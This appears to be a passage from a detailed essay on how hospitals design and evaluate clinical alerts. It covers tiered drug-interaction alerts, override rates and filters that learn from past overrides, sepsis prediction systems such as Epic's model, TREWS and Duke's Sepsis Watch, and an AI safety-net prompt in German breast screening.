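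The tiered design came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, describe how the three tiers later worked in that hospital's outpatient software:

| Tier | What the prescriber meets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, most severe | A red box. She cannot go on without dropping one of the two drugs | Phenelzine (an antidepressant) with dextroamphetamine (a stimulant), which can raise blood pressure to dangerous levels |
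| 2, medium | A yellow box. She must drop a drug or give a reason for going on | Clarithromycin (an antibiotic) with digoxin (a heart drug), which can reach toxic levels |
| 3, least severe | A line of text at the top of the screen, which she cannot respond to | Warfarin (a blood thinner) with simvastatin (for cholesterol) |

Prescribers at the tiered hospital accepted 29% of alerts, compared with 10% at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe alerts, compared with 34%, and 29% of the moderately severe ones, compared with 10%.

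Acceptance was 100% because the software would not let anyone order both drugs, whatever the prescriber thought of the alert. The 34% is more informative, because it means that prescribers who could dismiss a warning about the most dangerous pairs did so two times in three. The moderate alerts are better evidence for tiering, because prescribers at both hospitals could override them and those at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many.

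The study covered 71,350 alerts, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. But with only two hospitals, the study cannot show that tiering caused it. Prescribers at the tiered hospital may already have been more receptive to alerts, or may have treated patients for whom it was easier to find another drug. A slide on the results, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that the tiered hospital's prescribers had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. If so, the other hospital might have gained as much by deleting its most trivial alerts, without adding tiers. A higher acceptance rate also doesn't prove that patients were safer, since prescribers may have been right to override some of the alerts.

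A second test of tiering came in May 2015, when Brigham replaced its own software with Epic, a commercial record system, and a much longer commercial list of interactions. Alerts in all three tiers now interrupted prescribers, who could override any of them, and only a colour, an icon and a label distinguished the tiers. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the middle tier.

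The longer list explains part of the fall in acceptance, since it included more drug pairs that hardly mattered. However, acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. The old software stopped anyone from prescribing the cholesterol drugs gemfibrozil and simvastatin together, while under Epic prescribers accepted one of 27 alerts about them. Prescribers could override the alert for warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin in both systems, and acceptance of that alert fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

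In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was real but that other changes mattered more. The old software had shown each alert as soon as doctors chose the drug, and they had to answer each one. Epic showed the alerts in a batch when doctors signed their orders, after doing the work of entering them, and they could dismiss the whole batch with one click. Halving the interaction alerts was also a weaker test of alert fatigue than it sounds, because prescribers still saw all the other kinds of medication alert, and the total fell only from about 35 to about 28 per 100 orders.

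Wright and colleagues think that the loss of strong tiers probably did the most damage. They say that when the hospital added tiers to its old software, acceptance rose from 34% to 100% for top-tier alerts and from 10% to 29% for middle-tier alerts. Those figures come from Paterno and colleagues, who compared two hospitals rather than one hospital before and after a change. The evidence for tiering is therefore one comparison between hospitals and one before-and-after study in which several things changed at once. Both favour tiering, and it would be surprising if strong tiers made no difference, but neither study shows how much difference they make.

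### The Philadelphia trial

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a forceful alert about prescribing warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The antibiotic slows the body's removal of warfarin, so patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that had been shown to matter, which made it a good candidate for blocking.

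From August 2006 to February 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened when a clinician ordered both drugs, as was usual at the hospitals. In the other group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers deliberately made certifying inconvenient and called the result a "nearly hard stop".

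The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group, a larger change in prescribing than most alerts have produced.

However, four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because of the danger, although none of the four patients was injured, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously effective that denying it to the control group would be unethical.

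The researchers found the delays because they were monitoring for them. The trial's measure of success could not have revealed them. If a patient urgently needed the antibiotic and the doctor took three days to reorder it, that still counted as the desired response to the alert. The trial also randomised clinicians, not patients, so a blocked doctor could in principle have asked a colleague in the control group to enter the order, and that might have counted as success too.

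If clinicians in the near-hard-stop group had accepted alerts at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 orders instead of 111. The block therefore stopped about 85 extra orders and led to four known delays, or one for every 21 extra orders. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would have bled despite close monitoring, which the order counts don't show.

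Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, and that this was sometimes warranted, for instance in patients with HIV. By 2015, Brigham had placed the same pair in its second tier, where a doctor could go ahead after giving a reason such as "No reasonable alternatives". It reserved hard stops for combinations that an expert panel thought nobody should ever prescribe.

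An order for two drugs that should never be prescribed together is almost certainly wrong, so a hard stop is very unlikely to block a correct decision. The risk is greater with a combination that some patients need, because the stop can block a correct order. Few AI flags are nearly as likely to be right as an alert for a never-prescribe pair. The first section's invented example had a positive predictive value of one in four. At that rate, a hard stop on every flag would hold up three sound outputs for each bad one, and the hospital would need a quick way to release those three.

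Alerts can also go wrong in ways other than blocking an order. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, describes an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic courses in heart surgery. Surgical infections rose after it was introduced. The review still finds that almost all the alerts studied improved prescribing, and that most of the studies that measured patient outcomes found a benefit.

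*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. The review was limited to randomised trials and prospective controlled studies of interaction alerts. Eight studies qualified, with 43,413 patients in all. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the interactions they targeted. Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, not a statistically significant difference. The two reviews are compatible because the more favourable one also covers alerts about doses and laboratory results, which can use more information about the patient than a list of drug pairs does.

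### How often prescribers override alerts now

Prescribers still dismiss most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, examined 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%. Rates vary so much between studies that neither average is a good guide to what a particular hospital should expect.

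A "severe" label does not seem to help much by itself. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, although the system had classed all of them as very severe. Nearly half of these alerts concerned one combination, a blood-thinning tablet with a blood-thinning injection. The system searched for interactions over too long a period, so it probably flagged many patients who had just switched from one to the other. The hospital could have removed many false alarms by correcting that rule, without machine learning.

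Pharmacists at this hospital later reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of those cases. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. The reviewed cases may not have been typical, but if they were, about 1,080 overrides over the three years needed reconsidering, or roughly one a day. The figures suggest that prescribers were usually right to override the alerts but still missed something fairly often.

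*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, a 2022 study, reaches a similar result using a different method. Only one in eleven of the alerts raised by older patients' medication lists justified action before the next regular visit. Correctly overriding the rest would have produced an override rate of 91%, close to the rates that hospitals complain about. Doctors had not acted on the alerts that did justify action, but they may have heeded other important alerts that the researchers could not find. If a doctor had stopped one of the drugs in response to an alert, the interacting pair would no longer have been on the patient's list.

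An override rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to more than 90% in another. The reasons prescribers enter are not much more help. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and a prescriber may choose it because they have a careful plan or because it is the quickest way to close the alert. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, advises managers to track patient outcomes after overrides as well as the override rate.

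Prescribers can be much more receptive when an alert rests on a fact about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%), with acceptance at 96% in emergency departments and 48% in family and internal medicine. Acceptance varied even more with the patient's history. Prescribers accepted 40% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and, the study's counts imply, about 96% of the rest. They seem to have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could tolerate it again, which is often sensible, though past tolerance doesn't rule out later harm.

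### Filters that learn from past overrides

If prescribers dismiss nine alerts in ten, a program might learn to predict which ones they will dismiss and stop showing them. To build such a filter, a hospital trains a model on its old alerts, using facts about each order and patient and a label for whether the prescriber accepted or overrode the alert. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, a 2026 review, mentions the drug name, the documented severity and the patient's earlier tolerance as facts that machine-learning systems can use to refine alerts. The model uses such facts to estimate how likely a prescriber is to override a new alert, and the hospital suppresses alerts that score above a threshold it chooses.

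*Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, a 2024 review, reports that Lee and colleagues predicted overrides with 91% to 96% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because where prescribers override 90% of alerts, a program that always predicts an override is 90% accurate. Lee and colleagues cautioned that some of the alerts they filtered out might be important.

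The training labels are a more serious problem, because they record what prescribers did without showing whether they dismissed an alert because it was wrong or because they were tired. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 alerts, 90 are valid. Exhausted staff accept 30 of the valid alerts and override the other 970 alerts. A filter that predicts their behaviour perfectly will suppress those 970, including 60 valid ones. Its accuracy and the acceptance rate of the remaining 30 alerts will both be 100%, so the hospital will appear to have solved alert fatigue.

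The filter does no damage on the first day, since staff were already ignoring those 60 alerts. But showing fewer alerts is meant to let staff pay more attention to each one. If a filter kept all 90 valid alerts and removed only the invalid ones, and staff with time to read them heeded 80%, they would act on 72. With the filter trained on overrides, they can act on at most 30, even if they heed every valid alert they see.

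Suppressing an alert also prevents anyone from reviewing it later if the hospital keeps no list of hidden alerts. The pharmacists at the teaching hospital could review a bad override because the system had shown the alert and logged the response. The filter's mistakes will also be missing from the data for its next version, because prescribers cannot accept an alert they never see.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes filters that learn how individual prescribers respond to alerts. These could suit a specialist who knows a drug combination well and is tired of warnings about it. But a doctor who dismisses every warning would get the fewest, although she may need them most.

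Committees can make the same mistake without any machine learning. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts* advises hospitals to track override rates and user feedback when deciding which alerts to delete or edit. It also recommends including doctors, nurses and pharmacists in the group that decides, which offers some protection because a pharmacist can point out that a widely ignored alert is correct.

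An alert filter can learn from better evidence than doctors' overrides. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for signs in the record that a patient has tolerated the drug. If someone with a recorded penicillin allergy has since taken a related antibiotic without trouble, the allergy alert is probably false. Pharmacists can also judge a sample of old alerts, and the hospital can train the model on their verdicts. Their time is expensive, and the 2024 review notes that doctors may disagree about which alerts are safe to remove. Even so, the model would learn from judgments about the patient's risk instead of a busy prescriber's clicks.

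Little prospective evidence shows that suppressing alerts is safe. Yun and van Zundert (2026), in *Beyond Human Error*, a review of medication safety in intensive care, find that most of the evidence on filters comes from simulations, in which researchers apply the filter to old alerts and no prescriber works with the results. Chen and Tao (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–driven risk prediction of polypharmacy in older adults*, report that AI tools that predict medication risks also have little prospective evidence of clinical benefit. The 2026 review that describes personalised filters found only single-site studies showing that they are feasible.

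Some hospitals use machine-learning alerts with real patients. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies by healthcare leaders, describes MedAware, a commercial system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Compared with the hospital's older rule-based alerts, MedAware produced close to 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times more clinically relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes. The last figure is presumably per alert. If so, MedAware's alerts led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total. That could still be an improvement if the lost changes were unimportant, but the comparison doesn't show that they were.

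When two academic hospitals in Boston tried MedAware, 68.2% of its 10,668 alerts were ones that their existing system would not have produced. Reviewers checked a random sample of alerts against patients' records and judged 79.7% clinically valid. These results suggest that machine learning can find errors that fixed rules miss, but they do not show that it is safe to silence rules that prescribers ignore.

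Yun and van Zundert call for prospective non-inferiority trials, which would test whether patients are at least as safe with the filtered alerts as with the full set, within a margin agreed in advance. Such a trial would have to be very large if it measured harm to patients. Even after Holbrook and colleagues pooled eight studies, the range of uncertainty ran from a 44% reduction in the odds of a targeted interaction to a 34% increase. A trial could use fewer patients if pharmacists judged every suppressed alert and the researchers counted the valid ones, but it would then measure missed warnings rather than injuries.

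## Sepsis warnings: who answers the alert

A drug alert goes to whoever is ordering the drug, but a sepsis warning has no obvious recipient. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Prediction programs recalculate each patient's risk as new results enter the record, so an alert can appear at any hour, when no one is attending to that patient. The hospital has to decide how high the risk score must be to trigger an alert and who must respond.

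### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model that Epic, the record-system company, released in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. A flagged patient had a 12% chance of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. For every 1,000 stays, staff would have had to assess about 180 flagged patients to find a little over 20 of the 70 with sepsis.

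Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but the model missed two-thirds of cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to show when sepsis began.

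The burden also depends on what counts as a useful alert. One in eight flagged patients developed sepsis later in the stay. But if clinicians reassessed patients each time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have to assess 109 patients to find one case. The second figure better reflects the experience of a doctor deciding whether to act now.

Some of the correct alerts also came too late to help. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. The model looked accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when clinicians already suspected it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's success at identifying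 high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages seem to be the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without, so 50% would be no better than guessing. The commentary adds that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

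### TREWS: the treating doctor answers

Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) prompts the treating doctor or other prescriber to open a page in the patient's record and confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrives. The alert does not block other work, so it can go unanswered.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports two years of results from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, at five hospitals. TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, or roughly nine a day per hospital. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them, 73% within three hours. Other systems typically get responses to 6% to 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

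The main difference between TREWS and the Epic model at Michigan was that a larger share of TREWS alerts were right. About 25% of them concerned patients who met the criteria for sepsis when researchers checked the records afterwards, twice the Epic figure. A small number of alerts doesn't explain the high response rate to TREWS. Only 2.1% of these encounters involved sepsis, so TREWS produced about 3.2 alerts for each sepsis case, compared with about 2.6 flagged stays per case for the Epic model.

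Clinicians' verdicts often disagreed with those criteria. About half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients who did not meet the criteria, and they left unconfirmed 29% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who did. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient lacked the usual symptoms, or when it arrived in the evening or at night. They were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which suggests that even a well-liked system can produce too many alerts.

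Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at only one of the hospitals. TREWS had replaced a rule-based pop-up that one doctor called "irritating" because it prompted him to reorder a blood test whenever he opened the chart, even after he had ruled out sepsis. Clinicians did not feel they needed to understand the new model's calculations, but they wanted to see for themselves that a patient was ill. At their request, TREWS held back each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction, which made the alerts easier to verify but reduced the advance warning. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells the technology.

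### Prompt answers and lower mortality

Roy Adams and colleagues studied deaths among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. Mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. *When the algorithm passes the test* calls this research a trial, but the study did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow responses.

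Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result could show, at most, that a prompt response helps. A doctor who had already spotted the sepsis would also have confirmed it promptly, and would have treated the patient just as quickly without TREWS. Another explanation, from Freethink, is that alerts may have gone unanswered because the team was small or overwhelmed, and overwhelmed teams may lose more patients anyway.

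An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert that changes nobody's treatment. Half arrive on quiet shifts, when doctors answer 90% of alerts promptly and 10% of patients die. Half arrive on overloaded shifts, when doctors answer 50% promptly and 20% of patients die. Among the 700 patients whose alerts get a prompt answer, 95 die, or 13.6%. Among the other 300, 55 die, or 18.3%. Even though the alert has no effect on treatment, mortality is about 26% lower among patients whose alerts get a prompt answer.

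Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many such factors as possible, which should remove part of the bias. But a patient's record contains little information about how busy the staff were at the time. The clinicians were also more likely to dismiss correct alerts about patients who were severely ill in other ways, so the patients with confirmed alerts may have had a better prognosis from the start.

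A hospital has to withhold an alert from some patients to find out whether it saves lives. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial that does this on 45 wards. The software runs on every ward from the start, but staff cannot see its alerts at first. Every two months, the alerts become visible to staff on another five randomly chosen wards. The researchers compare deaths with and without visible alerts, regardless of how quickly staff respond. The trial's alert follows a simple bedside rule, so the result would not show whether TREWS saves lives.

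*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts assessed clinical outcomes as well as accuracy. One was a single-centre randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of various kinds of alert, found 19% lower mortality across 18 studies, but any non-randomised studies among them could share the bias described above.

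### Sepsis Watch: a nurse answers first

Before launching Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried sending alerts about deteriorating patients directly to frontline staff. Those alerts tired staff out and did not improve outcomes. For Sepsis Watch, the hospital instead sent the alerts to nurses on its rapid response team, who normally go to any patient in the hospital who suddenly gets worse.

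The nurse carries a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, red means high risk, orange medium and yellow low. For black and red cards, the nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks over the next few hours that the patient gets the recommended tests and antibiotics.

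Duke set its alert threshold by considering positive predictive value and how much work one nurse could do, and settled on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). TREWS, by contrast, had aimed for a sensitivity of 80% at each hospital. To check Duke's threshold, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay during three months in shadow mode. On an average day, the department had about 200 visits, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria, and seven more were at high risk.

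| | Epic model, first version | TREWS | Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who responds | Whoever the hospital chooses | The treating doctor or other prescriber | A nurse, who telephones the doctor |
| Alert rate | 18% of hospital stays | 6.7% of encounters | About 21 patients a day, or one visit in ten |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | About 25% | Not reported |
| Alerts answered | 13% at one health system | 89% | Not reported |
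| Confirmed as sepsis | Not reported | 38% of those evaluated | Not reported |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the patients and the definitions of sepsis differed. A more important limitation is that Sendak and colleagues do not report how often doctors agreed with the nurse, so their study of Sepsis Watch can't show whether the extra step produced better alerts or only moved the work to someone else. Building and launching Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees.

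### What the nurses took on

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses liked the work and took pride in it. One preferred it to turning and washing patients on the ward. Three of the eight had helped to develop the program, so they may have viewed it more favourably than other nurses would.

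The nurses had to review charts and make calls on top of their other duties. Neither Duke study reports how long this took per patient. If it took 15 minutes, which is only a guess, 21 patients a day would take more than five hours of nursing time.

Much of the nurses' skill was in dealing with the doctors, who hardly knew them before the program began. Some doctors at first suspected the calls were related to lawsuits. The nurses learned to group several patients into one call, to avoid the change of shift and to ask whether it was a good time. They mentioned details from the chart early on to show they had read it. Doctors sometimes asked why the program had scored a patient as high risk, but the nurses couldn't answer because the program didn't show the reasons for its scores.

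If a doctor was not worried about sepsis, the nurse usually did not press the point. One explained that the doctor was with the patient and she was only looking at a screen. This deference is reasonable, but it limits what a second reviewer can achieve. Another nurse said that telling an emergency doctor to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well". Nurses also sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call, which lost some of the time gained by the program's early warning.

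The doctors found the calls both useful and intrusive. They said they tended to ignore pop-ups, whereas a call got their attention at once and tired them less. Some had become more alert to sepsis generally. But one described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", particularly when it told him nothing new. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them.

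One doctor complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a call followed about an hour later. The program's definition of sepsis may explain this. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, which tested the model behind Sepsis Watch, counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture. If the tablet used the same definition, all 14 black-card patients each day already had a doctor who suspected infection, and only the seven red cards were predictions. A call about a black card could still usefully remind the doctor to finish the treatment, but it would hardly seem like a warning. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whose doctors had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

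Duke also had researchers from Data & Society, a research institute in New York, observe the doctors and nurses at work. According to Sendak and colleagues' summary of the early findings, statistics persuaded managers, while frontline staff wanted to hear about individual patients. The Sepsis Watch team also had to be careful not to challenge doctors' authority over their patients. It described the system as a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" with staff.

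### Revised models and newer evaluations

These results are now several years old. Researchers have since tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters in the emergency departments of another health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review. This kind of study tests the score but not the nurse's telephone call. The review also credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment at Duke, but the figures it gives, such as 62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, are from Duke before the launch.

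Another system also sends its alerts to nurses first. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports that emergency nurses passed about 55% of alerts to doctors. The developers chose nurses because they open patients' charts more often than doctors do, and a doctor with 15 to 20 patients may never open the chart that contains the alert. Deaths fell after the launch, but this was a before-and-after study, so other changes in care could have contributed.

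A nurse who screens out false alarms will also screen out some real cases. If she passes on 90% of the real cases, a doctor who would have acted on 70% of them without her must act on 78% of those he hears about to treat the same number of patients. The Duke doctors paid more attention to calls than to pop-ups, which suggests that this is achievable, though nobody there measured it.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, and it did better than the first version at all four. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, positive predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new one and 7% to 14% for the old. More than 100 organisations were still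 using the old version in August 2025.

The score needed to reach 60% sensitivity varied widely. The last column here follows from the published rates:

| Health system | Score needed | Positive predictive value | Encounters with sepsis, per 1,000 | Encounters flagged, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 41 | About 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 64 | About 150 |
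| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 35 | About 80 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 18 | About 50 |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could get far too many alerts or far too few. Even with the right threshold, staff at Michigan would have nearly four times as many flagged encounters per 1,000 as staff at MetroHealth. The model also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The Michigan test excluded 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, so the model caught only about 42% of all the hospital's cases in time. Some of the excluded patients were presumably so ill on arrival that staff could tell without the model.

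As in 2021, the alerts looked worse when the researchers counted each score separately. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per prediction, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. It concluded that hospitals probably could not sustain this workload in routine care.

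The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. It recommends silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate. It also suggests having bedside nurses screen the alerts, much as at Duke. At Michigan's patient volume, nurses would screen about 50 flagged encounters a day, more than twice as many as the Duke nurses handled, and about 44 would not involve sepsis.

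## Breast screening: fewer readers for low risk, a second look for high risk

In breast screening, an AI system can change how many radiologists read each scan or prompt one of them to look again. The radiologists are already looking at the scans, whereas a sepsis alert interrupts staff who are busy with something else. A Swedish trial used an AI score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. A German study kept both radiologists but prompted them to look again if they judged a scan normal and the AI had rated it highly suspicious.

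### Double reading

Breast screening programmes X-ray women without symptoms, and European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every scan. In Germany the two read it independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a *consensus conference*, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 German women. For every 1,000 women, radiologists made 2,000 readings and about 118 scans went to a consensus conference. Of the 1,000, 42 women came back for tests, ten had a biopsy and six had cancer.

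Double reading is uniform review applied to scans instead of AI outputs. It takes up a lot of breast radiologists' time, when they are scarce in many countries, and it still misses cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that is found before the next scheduled scan. Some of these grow between scans, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier scan.

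### The safety net in Germany

The German study, known as PRAIM, ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. It used Vara MG, a program that displays scans and rates them. One AI model picks out the least suspicious scans, and the program tags these as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The developers set this model's threshold to tag about 60% of scans. A separate model picks out the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining scans, about 40%, carry no tag.

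When the radiologist first reads the scans that the AI rated most suspicious, the program neither flags them nor marks anything on them. If she calls a scan suspicious, the program does nothing more. If she calls it normal, an alert appears, the program highlights the region that the AI rated as suspicious, and she has to accept or reject the suggestion. The study calls this a "safety net". It is an AI-triggered pause, and a soft stop because she can reject the suggestion. Most drug alerts appear whether or not the prescriber has already considered the interaction, but this alert appears only after the radiologist has formed a view that the AI's rating contradicts.

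In 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported software. Eisemann and colleagues call this the AI group, and they report what happened at each stage:

| Stage | Scans | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI group | 260,739 | |
| The AI rated the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the pause | 2,233 | 56% |
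| A radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 | 48% |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 highly suspicious scans without a pause, the radiologist had presumably spotted the problem already. Because the software waited for her answer before interrupting, it avoided 44% of the possible interruptions. Radiologists made about 368,500 readings with the AI-supported software, counting each radiologist's reading of a scan separately, so a pause appeared about once in 165 readings, or slightly more often if both radiologists sometimes saw one for the same scan. Someone who read 5,000 scans a year would see about 30 pauses, so alert fatigue is much less likely than it was for the prescribers in Boston.

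There was one cancer for every 11 pauses, a positive predictive value of about 9%. Radiologists accepted far more than 9% of the suggestions. This makes sense because accepting one only refers the scan to colleagues, whereas a doctor who accepts a drug alert gives up an order. The colleagues dropped half of these cases. Of the women they recalled, 38% had cancer, compared with 14% of all women recalled in the AI group.

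Some of the 204 cancers may have been found without the pause, although Eisemann and colleagues say that they would have gone undetected. For 152,970 women, only one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported software. If the other radiologist had already called a scan suspicious, the scan would have gone to a consensus conference anyway. The published counts do not separate such cases, so 204 is best read as an upper limit on the cancers that the pause added.

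More than 204 of the pauses could also have involved real cancers, because radiologists rejected 1,156 suggestions and some of those women may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for these cancers after two to three years of follow-up. A programme could also remove the option to reject. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader*, every scan above a set AI score went to the consensus conference, regardless of the radiologists' opinions. In Germany, that rule would have sent up to 1,156 more scans to meetings of at least three radiologists. They might have found more cancers, but more of the scans at each meeting would probably have been false alarms.

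### Reading time per cancer found

The AI-supported software recorded median reading times of 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. If each of the 2,233 pauses involved a 99-second reading, these readings took 61 hours, or 18 minutes for each cancer found. Radiologists would have had to read those scans anyway, so the extra time was only 69 seconds per scan compared with an untagged scan, or about 13 minutes per cancer.

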